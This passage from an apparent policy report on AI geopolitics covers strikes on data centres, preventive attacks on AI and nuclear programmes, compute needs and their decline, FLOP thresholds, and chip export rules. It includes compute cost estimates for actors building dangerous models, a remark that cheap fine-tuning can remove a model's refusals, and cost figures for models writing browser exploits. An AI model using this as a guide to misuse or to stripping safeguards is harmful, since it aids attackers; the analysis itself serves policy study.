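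A second AWS zone in Bahrain failed in April, which took the whole region offline. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had struck Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain again (The Jerusalem Post, *Iranian forces claim to strike Amazon data infrastructure sites in Bahrain*), but this claim had no independent confirmation at the time. In September, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). Most customers had already moved, often using backups.

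In October, Ukrainian drones disabled three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. Russians had trouble sending email, making payments and navigating. The Kaluga site draws 63 megawatts and is the largest in the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. On 19 October, a Russian ballistic missile destroyed the equipment at a data centre belonging to the Ukrainian company Datagroup, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026).

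The Yandex sites also housed three supercomputers built from Nvidia A100s, American-designed chips that Russia will struggle to replace. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (2026) predicts that the strikes will set Russian AI back further but have minimal effect on the global race, in which Russia was already far behind.

These attacks are good evidence that minor states can strike data centres. Iran and Ukraine, both minor states, reached the fourth step of the ladder with drones. Data centres are large and immobile, and they depend on cooling units and generators that stand in the open, so an attacker can shut one down without hitting the computers. The attacks are much weaker evidence that a state would bomb a data centre to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage in AI. All of them took place in wars that had begun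 for other reasons, and there is no documented case of a bombing with that motive. The historian O'Brien (2026), in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, nevertheless expects governments to treat data centres as legitimate strategic targets from now on, including in conflicts short of war.

Distance still protects the data centres on the leaders' own territory. The Gulf sites are within easy reach of Iran, whereas the largest American data centres are on the other side of the world. A minor state would need long-range missiles, or agents inside the country, to strike one of the American sites. It could much more easily hit the leader's chips in a neighbouring country.

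### Small nuclear powers

Nuclear weapons protect a state only if some would survive an enemy's first strike, leaving it able to retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might undermine this by finding mobile missile launchers, detecting submarines from the traces they leave in the sea, or improving defences against the few missiles launched in retaliation.

Advances in AI that make nuclear weapons easier to find would worry some countries sooner than others. Britain and France each keep at least one missile submarine on patrol at all times. Pakistan and North Korea depend mostly on land-based weapons, and North Korea's arsenal is small. If a leading state's AI became good at spotting launchers in satellite images, North Korea might fear losing its entire deterrent at once.

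The precautions could be dangerous even if the fear turned out to be wrong. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, describe three. A government could let more people order a launch, so that an enemy could not paralyse its arsenal by killing one leader. It could build a "dead hand", a system that launches automatically unless someone keeps sending the right code. A weak state could also hide a stockpile in a remote place and threaten to set it off there, hoping that the prospect of a nuclear winter would restrain its enemies. Each precaution makes it more likely that an accident or one officer's decision will set off nuclear weapons.

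A frightened nuclear power might instead attack the AI project itself. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a government might risk a limited cyber or conventional strike on data centres or chip factories if it believed that the country leading in AI also wanted to avoid nuclear war and that the fighting would therefore stay limited. They have China and Russia in mind, but North Korea could reason the same way.

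Nuclear weapons also fail to deter many threats. Goldstein and Salib point out that the American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States would not risk its own cities over Ukraine. They expect a country with a large lead in AI could win proxy wars, in which great powers back opposing sides, without provoking a nuclear response. The fighting would take place in minor states, most of which have no nuclear weapons.

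### The Vassal's Wager

A country that cannot stop the leaders in AI or defend itself against them can ally with one and hope that its ally wins. Some analysts call this the "Vassal's Wager". Japan, Australia and much of Europe already depend on the United States for their defence, so they would be continuing their existing policy.

The wager succeeds only if the chosen leader develops the most powerful AI first, keeps control of it, and avoids a catastrophic war on the way. If the chances of these are 60, 80 and 80 per cent, each assuming the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all three is about 38 per cent. The numbers are illustrative, but the combined chance will always be lower than the smallest of the three if none of them is certain.

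After that, the ally faces Fearon's commitment problem with its own protector. A leader that is still competing needs its allies' ports, factories, data centres and votes, which gives them some influence over it. After a decisive victory, it would no longer need these. The ally would then have no recourse if its protector broke its promises or violated the ally's sovereignty.

This outlook is too bleak if AI develops gradually, because the protector would still need its allies and the alliance would work much like existing ones. The Netherlands, for example, would be useful to the United States as long as American companies needed ASML's machines. An ally could also bargain for benefits that would be hard to take back, such as chips on its own soil.

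But hosting chips can also make an ally a target. Iran struck the UAE and Bahrain, which hosted American military bases and data centres, for their connection to the United States. Iran has also threatened Stargate UAE, a planned ten-square-mile AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE was reportedly reviewing the project by September 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

### When a stronger state attacks first

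Strong states have more often attacked the programmes of weaker ones than the reverse. There are no cases involving AI yet, so the best evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes.

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, because Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Evidence that emerged much later indicates that Iraq wanted the reactor for know-how it could use if it later acquired a reactor better suited to making plutonium. The attack probably sped up Iraq's weapons programme. Afterwards, Iraq began a far more determined effort to build a bomb, and it was close to being able to do so when the Gulf War interrupted the work in 1991.

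Israel's attack on a reactor in eastern Syria in September 2007 seems to have gone better. Syria did not retaliate and is not known to have rebuilt the reactor. But its civil war began less than four years later, so it is hard to tell how long the strike would have delayed a stable government's nuclear program.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. It changed their speed until they broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Hendrycks and colleagues use it as their model for covert sabotage of an AI project. Stuxnet did not cause a war, but Iran replaced the broken machines and later installed many more.

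In June 2025, the United States attacked three Iranian nuclear sites and dropped 14 of its largest bunker-busting bombs. The Union of Concerned Scientists noted that an early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at only a few months. The Pentagon soon estimated one to two years. A wider American and Israeli campaign followed in 2026. Afterwards, the International Atomic Energy Agency could not account for 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further. War on the Rocks concluded that the two campaigns had made this stockpile harder to find.

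Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* covers every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another state's nuclear facilities. Governments were more likely to attack if they believed the other state might use nuclear weapons or otherwise become aggressive. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them. Their *Attacking the Atom* examines the effects of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. It finds some evidence that peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme, and concludes that such strikes are more effective than sceptics think but less effective than advocates promise.

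There is little evidence on peacetime attacks against nuclear programmes. Good Authority, a site where political scientists write about current events, counted only two between 1941 and the time of its article, Israel's strikes on Iraq and Syria. It also noted that Israel had already fought several wars involving both countries. A state that fears a neighbour's AI programme may therefore be much more likely to attack if the two have recently been at war.

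Iran had stopped short of building a nuclear bomb but could have moved towards one quickly, a position that scholars call nuclear threshold capability. According to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026), this seems at first to have discouraged a stronger American response to attacks by Iran's allies in the region, but in the end it left Iran less secure. A minor state's half-finished AI programme could have the same drawback, since it might be advanced enough to frighten a stronger state but not to protect its owner.

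An AI programme would be easier to damage than a nuclear one but harder to eliminate. Data centres are more exposed than enrichment plants under mountains, and a country under an embargo could not easily replace destroyed chips. But its engineers could carry a finished model's weights out of the country on a few hard drives. Inspectors can lose track of 440 kilograms of uranium, and the drives would be even harder to track. A strike would therefore be most effective during training, when the attacker has the least evidence of what the model will be able to do.

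### Whether withholding chips can look like a threat

Withholding chips is a much less violent way to slow a minor state's AI programme than bombing it. If the programme never gets enough chips to alarm the state's rivals, they have no reason to attack it, so export controls may avert some preventive strikes.

Compute controls could also provoke an attack. In the model, a state with a 30 per cent chance of a successful attack both now and later prefers to wait. Suppose an embargo convinces its government that the state will fall far behind and that its later chance will be only 10 per cent. The value of waiting then drops from 0.28 to 0.10. The embargo does not weaken the state's drones or hackers, so its chance of success today is still 30 per cent, and attacking becomes the better choice.

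The best-known precedent is Japan in 1941. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets and in effect cut off its oil, most of which came from America. Japan's leaders knew their navy would run short of fuel within a couple of years, and they attacked in December. Historians disagree about how much the embargo contributed to the war, since Japan had been fighting in China for years and its ambitions were growing. But the embargo persuaded Japan's leaders that their position would get worse the longer they waited.

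A lack of AI chips threatens a state more slowly and less clearly than a lack of oil. A navy cannot operate without fuel, but a country without the latest chips can still rent computing power, run open-weight models or buy from Huawei. No state is known to have gone to war over chip controls. China, the main target of American controls, has responded by restricting its own exports and building up its chip industry. The risk of war seems greatest for a state that has good means of attack, a hostile relationship with a leading AI power and no other source of computing power. North Korea fits this description best. Most minor states have so little chance of stopping a leading power's project that they would resent an embargo but not go to war over it.

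### Doubts about a decisive advantage

Every argument for preventive attack depends on the fear that a leader in AI could dominate everyone else. Critics doubt that this is possible. To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, the leader would have to disable almost all of the rival's warheads, since a few survivors could destroy the leader's largest cities. Delaney accepts that an early superintelligence would struggle to do this and might well leave dozens of warheads working. A reader who looked into the question and commented on Delaney's essay put the chance of a decisive advantage at under 10 per cent, while Delaney put it at over 50.

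Goldstein and Salib are also unsure that AI could defeat a nuclear arsenal. The weapons are old, simple, and not connected to networks that a hacker could enter. Submarines hide under hundreds of feet of water, and even a highly intelligent AI could not recover a sound drowned out by the sea. The systems that transmit launch orders may be more vulnerable, but a government that foresaw the danger would strengthen them.

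These objections mainly reassure countries that have nuclear weapons or a reliable ally that does. An AI leader could dominate Bolivia or Kazakhstan without overcoming any nuclear arsenal. It would need only a large advantage in cyberattacks, drones and economic pressure, and some confidence that no nuclear power would intervene. So minor states could have good reason to fear an AI leader even if a worldwide decisive advantage is impossible.

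Katzke and Futerman argue that AI would give a decisive advantage only if it produced a sudden leap in military power. If progress were gradual, rivals could keep up by running their own projects, or interfere once they saw where the leader was heading. China might keep up, but few minor states could. Most would have to follow at a distance, using published or stolen models.

Delaney notes that there is no clear line at which an AI project becomes threatening, so the leading state could add computing power in small steps and never give its rivals an obvious moment to act. But uncertainty can also cause an attack, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which Iraq did not intend to use to make plutonium for a bomb. More openness would correct such mistakes, although Delaney warns that it might also show a government that its rival is further ahead than expected.

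Political leaders may also see nothing to fear, because AI reaches most people as a commercial product. Another reader of Delaney's essay expects even superintelligence to look mostly harmless from outside, with its military uses developing slowly and out of sight. Rival governments would then respond much as they did when armies began to use computers, without going to war. This may well be the most likely course, and it makes a preventive attack less probable. But it would not make the weaker states safer, because by the time their governments became alarmed, their chance of stopping the leader in AI might already have fallen from p to p′.

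## How much computing power dangerous capabilities take, and how fast the amount falls

Whether a minor state or a terrorist group could build a dangerous model depends on how much computing power the model takes. Training a leading model from scratch can take more than a million times as much computing power as adapting an existing one. The requirement also falls every year as methods improve, so a shortage of chips that stops an actor today may not stop it in 2029.

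### Training from scratch

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Engineers estimate the size of a training run with a simple rule:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters here are the model's weights. For each token, training takes about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to correct the model. Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Many newer models use only some of their weights for any one token, and the rule counts only those.

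A second formula gives what a set of chips can supply:

FLOP = chips × rated speed × utilisation × seconds

An H100's rated speed is about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Utilisation is the share of that speed the training run achieves, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. At 40 per cent utilisation, 1,000 H100s running for a year (31.5 million seconds) supply

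1,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A developer who can manage with less precision, using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, gets about twice as many operations per second from an H100.

At $30,000 a chip, 1,000 H100s cost $30 million. Almost any government could afford that, and so could a rich criminal group. The chips draw a little over a megawatt before cooling, and the machines would fit in an ordinary warehouse.

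They would still fall short of the leading developers' training runs, though by less than most outsiders thought until recently. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), released figures that AI companies normally keep secret. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 1,000 H100s eight years, or 8,000 of them one year. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 1,000 H100s forty years.

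Anthropic's disclosure worried some supporters of compute controls. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, called it really bad news for international agreements that rely on checking compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would publish new training methods on the assumption that governments monitored every cluster large enough to exploit them. If 8,000 H100s are enough, there are many more clusters to monitor. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's strongest models having used more. He guessed that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that matching it with the better methods of late 2026 would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP.

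A newcomer would also need more computing power than a single training run takes. If renting an H100 costs $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $140 million. Anthropic's computing bill for July to September 2026 was almost $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Much of that paid for serving customers, but some paid for experiments and runs that never became products. A state that could not hire the leading AI companies' engineers or copy their methods would have to repeat some of those experiments.

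### Adapting a finished model

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples to change its behaviour. A hospital might use it to improve a model's medical answers, or a criminal to stop a model refusing requests. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute of the original training. For a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, that is at most a month on 1,000 H100s.

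Many jobs take far less than this. By the rule above, fine-tuning an open-weight model with 70 billion weights on 100 million tokens, roughly the text of a thousand books, takes 6 × 70 billion × 100 million, or 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One H100 could do this in thirty hours, and sixteen could do it in two. At $2 per chip-hour, the job costs $60. No limit on chip sales could prevent a job of this size without also cutting off universities and small businesses.

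Fine-tuning mostly redirects abilities the model already has. A few thousand examples can change a model's manner or remove its refusals, but they will not make a model that is weak at programming strong at it. What the actor can achieve therefore depends mainly on how good a model it can obtain.

### Biological models

Some models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Scientists use them to predict a protein's shape or design a new protein, and biosecurity researchers worry that they could also help someone alter a toxin or a virus.

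Biological AI models take far less computing power to train than leading language models. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic sequence, so its training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which greatly improved the prediction of protein shapes, took only about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP.

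| Job | FLOP | Time on 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 40 years |
| Training a model at the level most 2026 Claude models stayed below | 10²⁶ | 8 years |
| Training GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 19 months |
| Training Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 9 weeks |
| Fine-tuning with 1% of 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁴ | 4 weeks |
| Training AlphaFold 2 | 3 × 10²¹ | 2 hours |
| Fine-tuning 70 billion weights on 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 2 minutes |

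President Biden recognised this difference in October 2023, when he ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or above 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A thousand H100s can perform 10²³ FLOP in about three days, and many universities and drug companies have enough chips to do so within weeks.

Restricting training data may work better than restricting compute. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data, and the model handles such viruses poorly. But its weights are public, so someone with the missing sequences could try to add them by fine-tuning. A biological model also produces only a sequence or a prediction, so its user still has to do the laboratory work. AI gave novices in the 2026 trial little measurable help with that work.

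### Running a model

A trained model performs about two operations per weight for each token it reads or writes. Memory is usually the harder constraint. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least thirteen of them. Once loaded, though, the model can serve many users at once, because a chip can fetch a weight from memory once and apply it to a batch of conversations.

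A small cluster of 1,000 H100s could run about 20,000 AI agents at once, where an agent is one session of a model that works through a task step by step by itself. This estimate assumes that the model uses 50 billion weights for each token and that each H100 runs at 10 per cent of its rated speed while generating text. Each H100 then produces about 1,000 tokens a second, enough for twenty agents that each write 50 tokens a second, which is faster than anyone can type. The true number of agents might be several times lower, because agents on long tasks need extra memory for the text they are working with.

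Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents the world's AI chips could run. High-bandwidth memory limits AI chip production, so they estimated the number of chips from projected memory shipments for 2025 to 2027, then multiplied it by the number of agents each chip can run. They concluded that these chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models, or about 1.9 billion using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model. An actor with one ten-thousandth of the chips could run 190,000 of the DeepSeek agents around the clock.

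The benefit of running many agents depends on the task. Hackers can have thousands of agents look for flaws in different programs, and a computer can check whether an attack works. In a biology laboratory with only two people to do the pipetting, a twenty-thousandth agent adds nothing because the work is limited by what those two people can do.

Individual attacks may be cheap to run as well. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from fixes that had not yet reached users. At $2 per GPU-hour, $1,000 rents sixteen H100s for about thirty hours. Breaking into the AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range cost a median of $168, though that took a closed model.

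Chip speed is an increasingly poor guide to how many agents a cluster can run. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A rule that measures chips only by operations per second will miss some of this growth.

### How fast the requirement falls

Training a model to a given standard takes less compute each year, because researchers find better designs, data and training methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measures this trend using a statistical model that puts the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each test on a single scale, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same test. The paper then estimates how much less compute newer models needed to reach the same point on that scale.

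One estimate is that the computing power needed to train a given model falls about sixfold a year, somewhat faster than earlier estimates. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years. Training it on 1,000 H100s would take eight years today, but under three months with the methods available in two years.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports a faster decline. It tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, and finds that this cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

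Ho and colleagues estimate the operations needed to train a model, whereas Roodman and Bye track the price customers pay to use one. That price also falls when chips get cheaper, when engineers fit more users on each chip, and when competition cuts profits. It can also fall because a company sells at a loss, as one reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and that the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. This may be because the first company to reach that score can briefly charge extra.

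*The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to separate these causes. It found that the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year, and attributed about threefold of this to better algorithms. The figure of 13 is therefore more useful for estimating what a group will pay for access to someone else's model, and is the wrong one for predicting when a small state could train its own.

Sixfold may be too low for followers, however, because developers trying to match an existing model can study published methods, train on a stronger model's answers, and skip approaches that others have found not to work. The LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach an already achieved level of capability falls. Its mean estimate is near 60-fold a year, but a few extreme cases pull this up, and the post treats the median of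 about 16-fold as more reliable. The data leave out most closed models, because their developers do not publish how much compute they used. Nearly all minor states are followers, so an estimate near 16-fold deserves some weight even though the evidence for it is thin.

The computing power needed to run a capable model has fallen to the level of a home computer. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several common measures. Gaming PCs use such cards, and one with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold about 50 billion weights if each takes up half a byte. Small models may be less capable than these measures suggest, because developers can train them with popular tests in mind, and a model that answers exam questions well may still fail at a task that takes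 two days. A single card also runs only a few agents. But even if the true lag were two years, governments could do very little with chip controls to stop people from running these models, since there are many millions of gaming PCs.

### How long a shortage of chips can hold

Suppose that training a certain dangerous model takes C FLOP today and that an actor can muster only H. Call the ratio of the two R, so R = C/H. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is C divided by gᵗ. The actor catches up when this equals H, which happens after

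t = ln(R) / ln(g)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. An actor with a hundredth of the necessary compute catches up in 4.2 years if g is 3, and in 2.6 years if g is 6.

| Compute needed ÷ compute held | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 2.5 years |

Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the shortage, making the shortage ten times worse adds only a fixed amount of time, about 1.3 years when g is 6. Halving an actor's stock of chips adds less than five months, and doubling it through smuggling shortens the delay by the same amount.

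So far the actor's own compute has stayed the same. If it grows by a factor of h each year, the gap closes from both sides and the formula becomes

t = ln(R) / (ln(g) + ln(h))

The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *ai chip production*, so a state that merely kept its share of the total would have an h of 3.3. Growth has slowed since, and the power of the chips sold each quarter now rises about 2.5-fold a year. A state under a tight embargo might have an h below 1, because some of its chips would fail and it could not replace them. With R = 100, the results are:

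| The actor's own compute | g = 3 | g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| shrinks by a fifth each year | 5.3 years | 2.9 years |
| stays the same | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| grows 2.5-fold a year | 2.3 years | 1.7 years |
| grows 3.3-fold a year | 2.0 years | 1.5 years |

Export controls can change how far a state's compute falls short of what a dangerous capability requires, and how fast that compute grows, but they have little effect on how fast the requirement falls. If the requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, an embargo that stops a state's compute from growing 3.3-fold a year delays the state by about two years. If it falls by a factor of 6, the same embargo delays the state by only about one year.

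An actor can often finish a training run sooner by waiting to start it. With 1,000 H100s and today's methods, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes eight years. If g is 6, meaning the computing required falls sixfold each year, an actor that waits a year and then uses the methods available at that point needs sixteen months of computing, so it finishes after two years and four months in total. An idle cluster is therefore weak evidence that its owner has given up.

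The formula assumes that the actor learns of every new method immediately. Leading companies now keep many of their methods secret, and an actor that gets each improvement a year late needs a year longer to reach a dangerous capability if its compute stays the same. Protecting algorithms from theft can therefore delay the actor as much as the embargo in the last example. For the same reason, Plan A's policy of publishing advances looks riskier after Anthropic's disclosure.

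The value of g may change. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects capabilities to advance faster as AI takes over more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much. If g doubled from 6 to 12, an actor with a hundredth of the necessary compute would catch up in under two years. Progress could also slow for small developers in particular, since some improvements may help only in very large runs.

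For anyone who can get hold of finished weights, the formula is beside the point.

### Who gains when training gets cheaper

Better methods help leading AI developers as well as those behind them. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe two effects in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The access effect is that more actors can reach a given capability as its cost falls. The performance effect is that every actor can reach a higher capability with the compute it already has.

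Suppose a leader can use 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model and a follower can use 10²⁵. If methods improve sixfold a year and both have access to them, then in two years the follower could train a model that would take 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods, close to the largest known training run of 2025. The leader could by then train one that would take 3.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP today. The follower would have gained a capability that may be dangerous, even though the leader would still have a hundred times as much compute.

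The leader therefore tends to reach each dangerous capability first. The follower's delay is t in the same formula, with R now the ratio between the two actors' compute. If the leader has a hundred times as much compute and g is 6, defenders have about two and a half years to repair software, stockpile vaccines or improve the screening of DNA orders. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest developers have a special responsibility to test their models for new dangers and share what they find. They also want governments to prepare for dangerous capabilities becoming widely available, and to intervene against the spread of the worst ones.

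Defenders benefit from this period only if the leader looks for the danger and tells them about it, and if nobody steals or publishes the weights before it ends. They also need something useful to do with the time, which is easier to find in software than in biology. Defenders in most minor states do not have the leading model. A hospital in Bolivia depends on an American or Chinese company to give it early access, or on its software suppliers to send it fixes.

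Some evidence on hacking is reassuring. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident since the release of Claude Fable 5. But the polls cover only a few months, and by the formula followers would not have had time to train a comparable model, so the polls are better evidence about the leader's safeguards and customers than about what happens once a capability has spread.

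### The dispute over FLOP thresholds

Several laws use training FLOP to decide which models need closer attention. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who considers such fixed limits "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her main objection is that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. A training threshold doesn't count the extra compute a developer can use when running a model, for instance by letting it reason for longer or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best answer. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of finding a working attack on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a better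 than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one in a hundred attempts.

Developers can also produce a highly capable model with a small training run. In distillation, they train a new model on the answers of a stronger one, which takes much less compute than training it to learn the same skills from raw text. Or they can build on an existing model, in which case a law that counts only the compute they add may not cover the resulting model.

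A fixed threshold also covers a growing number of models that are no longer remarkable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 would exceed 10²⁶. Regulators might struggle to examine them all. One remedy is a relative threshold, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, which would cover a roughly steady number of models each year. This suits regulators interested in the frontier, but it is a poor fit for controlling misuse by small actors, because the threshold would rise while the compute needed for a given dangerous capability fell.

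Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute thresholds as a first filter to identify models that regulators can then examine more closely. Compute is easy to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. Heim and Koessler accept that thresholds are insufficient on their own and need updating, and they argue that regulators can use both compute and capability by supplementing the filter with capability tests.

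They see particular promise in "effective compute", which multiplies the FLOP of a run by the improvement in methods since some base year. If methods have improved sixfold, a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 1.2 × 10²⁶. This would deal with much of Hooker's complaint about changing methods. But the regulator would need to know how efficient each company's methods are, which is among the companies' most closely guarded secrets.

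Anthropic supported SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that the higher threshold alone could miss quite capable models, and that regulators should also consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, the change would newly cover more of its own models than of theirs. A lower threshold would cover more of the capable models but also more harmless ones, which worsens the problem of how many models are covered.

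Hooker is right that FLOP is a poor measure of how dangerous a particular model is, and small biological models are the clearest example. Heim and Koessler's defence holds up for companies that obey the law and train large models. A terrorist group will not report its training runs, so a rule aimed at it has to bind whoever supplies the computing power. A cloud company can hardly overlook a customer who uses seven million H100-hours, which is what 10²⁵ FLOP takes, but the thirty hours needed to fine-tune a 70-billion-weight model look like any other small job.

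## Licensing, tracking and smuggling of AI chips

An export control forbids sending listed goods abroad without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes these rules for AI chips and issues the licences. Because American companies design most AI chips, BIS's decisions affect buyers almost everywhere.

### How a licence works

Suppose a company abroad orders 125 servers with eight H100s each, for a cluster of 1,000 chips. The seller first checks whether the control list covers the chip. The main test is total processing performance (TPP), the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. For an H100 working on 16-bit numbers, this is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. The list covers every chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, including the fastest gaming cards. It also covers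 some slower chips that have a lot of computing power for their area.

Whether a seller needs a licence also depends on the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and Country Group D:5 contains those under an American arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 of them, including China, Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Sudan. Russia, Belarus, Myanmar and Somalia are also in the group. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, sellers also need a licence for groups D:1 and D:4, which reflect national security and missile concerns and include Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Kenya and Bolivia are in none of these groups, so a seller can generally ship the 1,000 chips there without a licence, unless the buyer's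 parent company has its headquarters in an arms-embargoed country.

If the sale needs a licence, the seller applies for it and names the chips, the recipient and the intended use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and other departments review the application, either case by case or with a "presumption of denial", which nearly always means a refusal. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for sales to China of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory speed, such as Nvidia's H200. The seller must certify, among other things, that American customers will not have to wait longer for their chips, that shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of those to American customers, and that the recipient screens anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent American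 laboratory must also test each shipment.

The other arms-embargoed countries stayed under the presumption of denial, so on paper a Libyan university is less likely to get an H200 than a Chinese company is.

Most AI chips are made in Taiwan, but the United States also claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on its technology, including when one foreign company resells them to another. Deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison, and BIS can impose civil penalties of up to twice the value of the goods. In February 2026 it announced the maximum penalty, $252 million, against Applied Materials for sending $126 million of chipmaking equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary (Gerut 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). Such fines can deter a large manufacturer but are much less of a threat to a shell company with no money.

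### From the 2022 rule to the 2026 rule

The first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, applied to chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, whose connections were slow enough to avoid the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection-speed test and extended the controls to more countries. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was slow enough to fall below the new limits. The US government restricted the H20 in April 2025 but relented in July.

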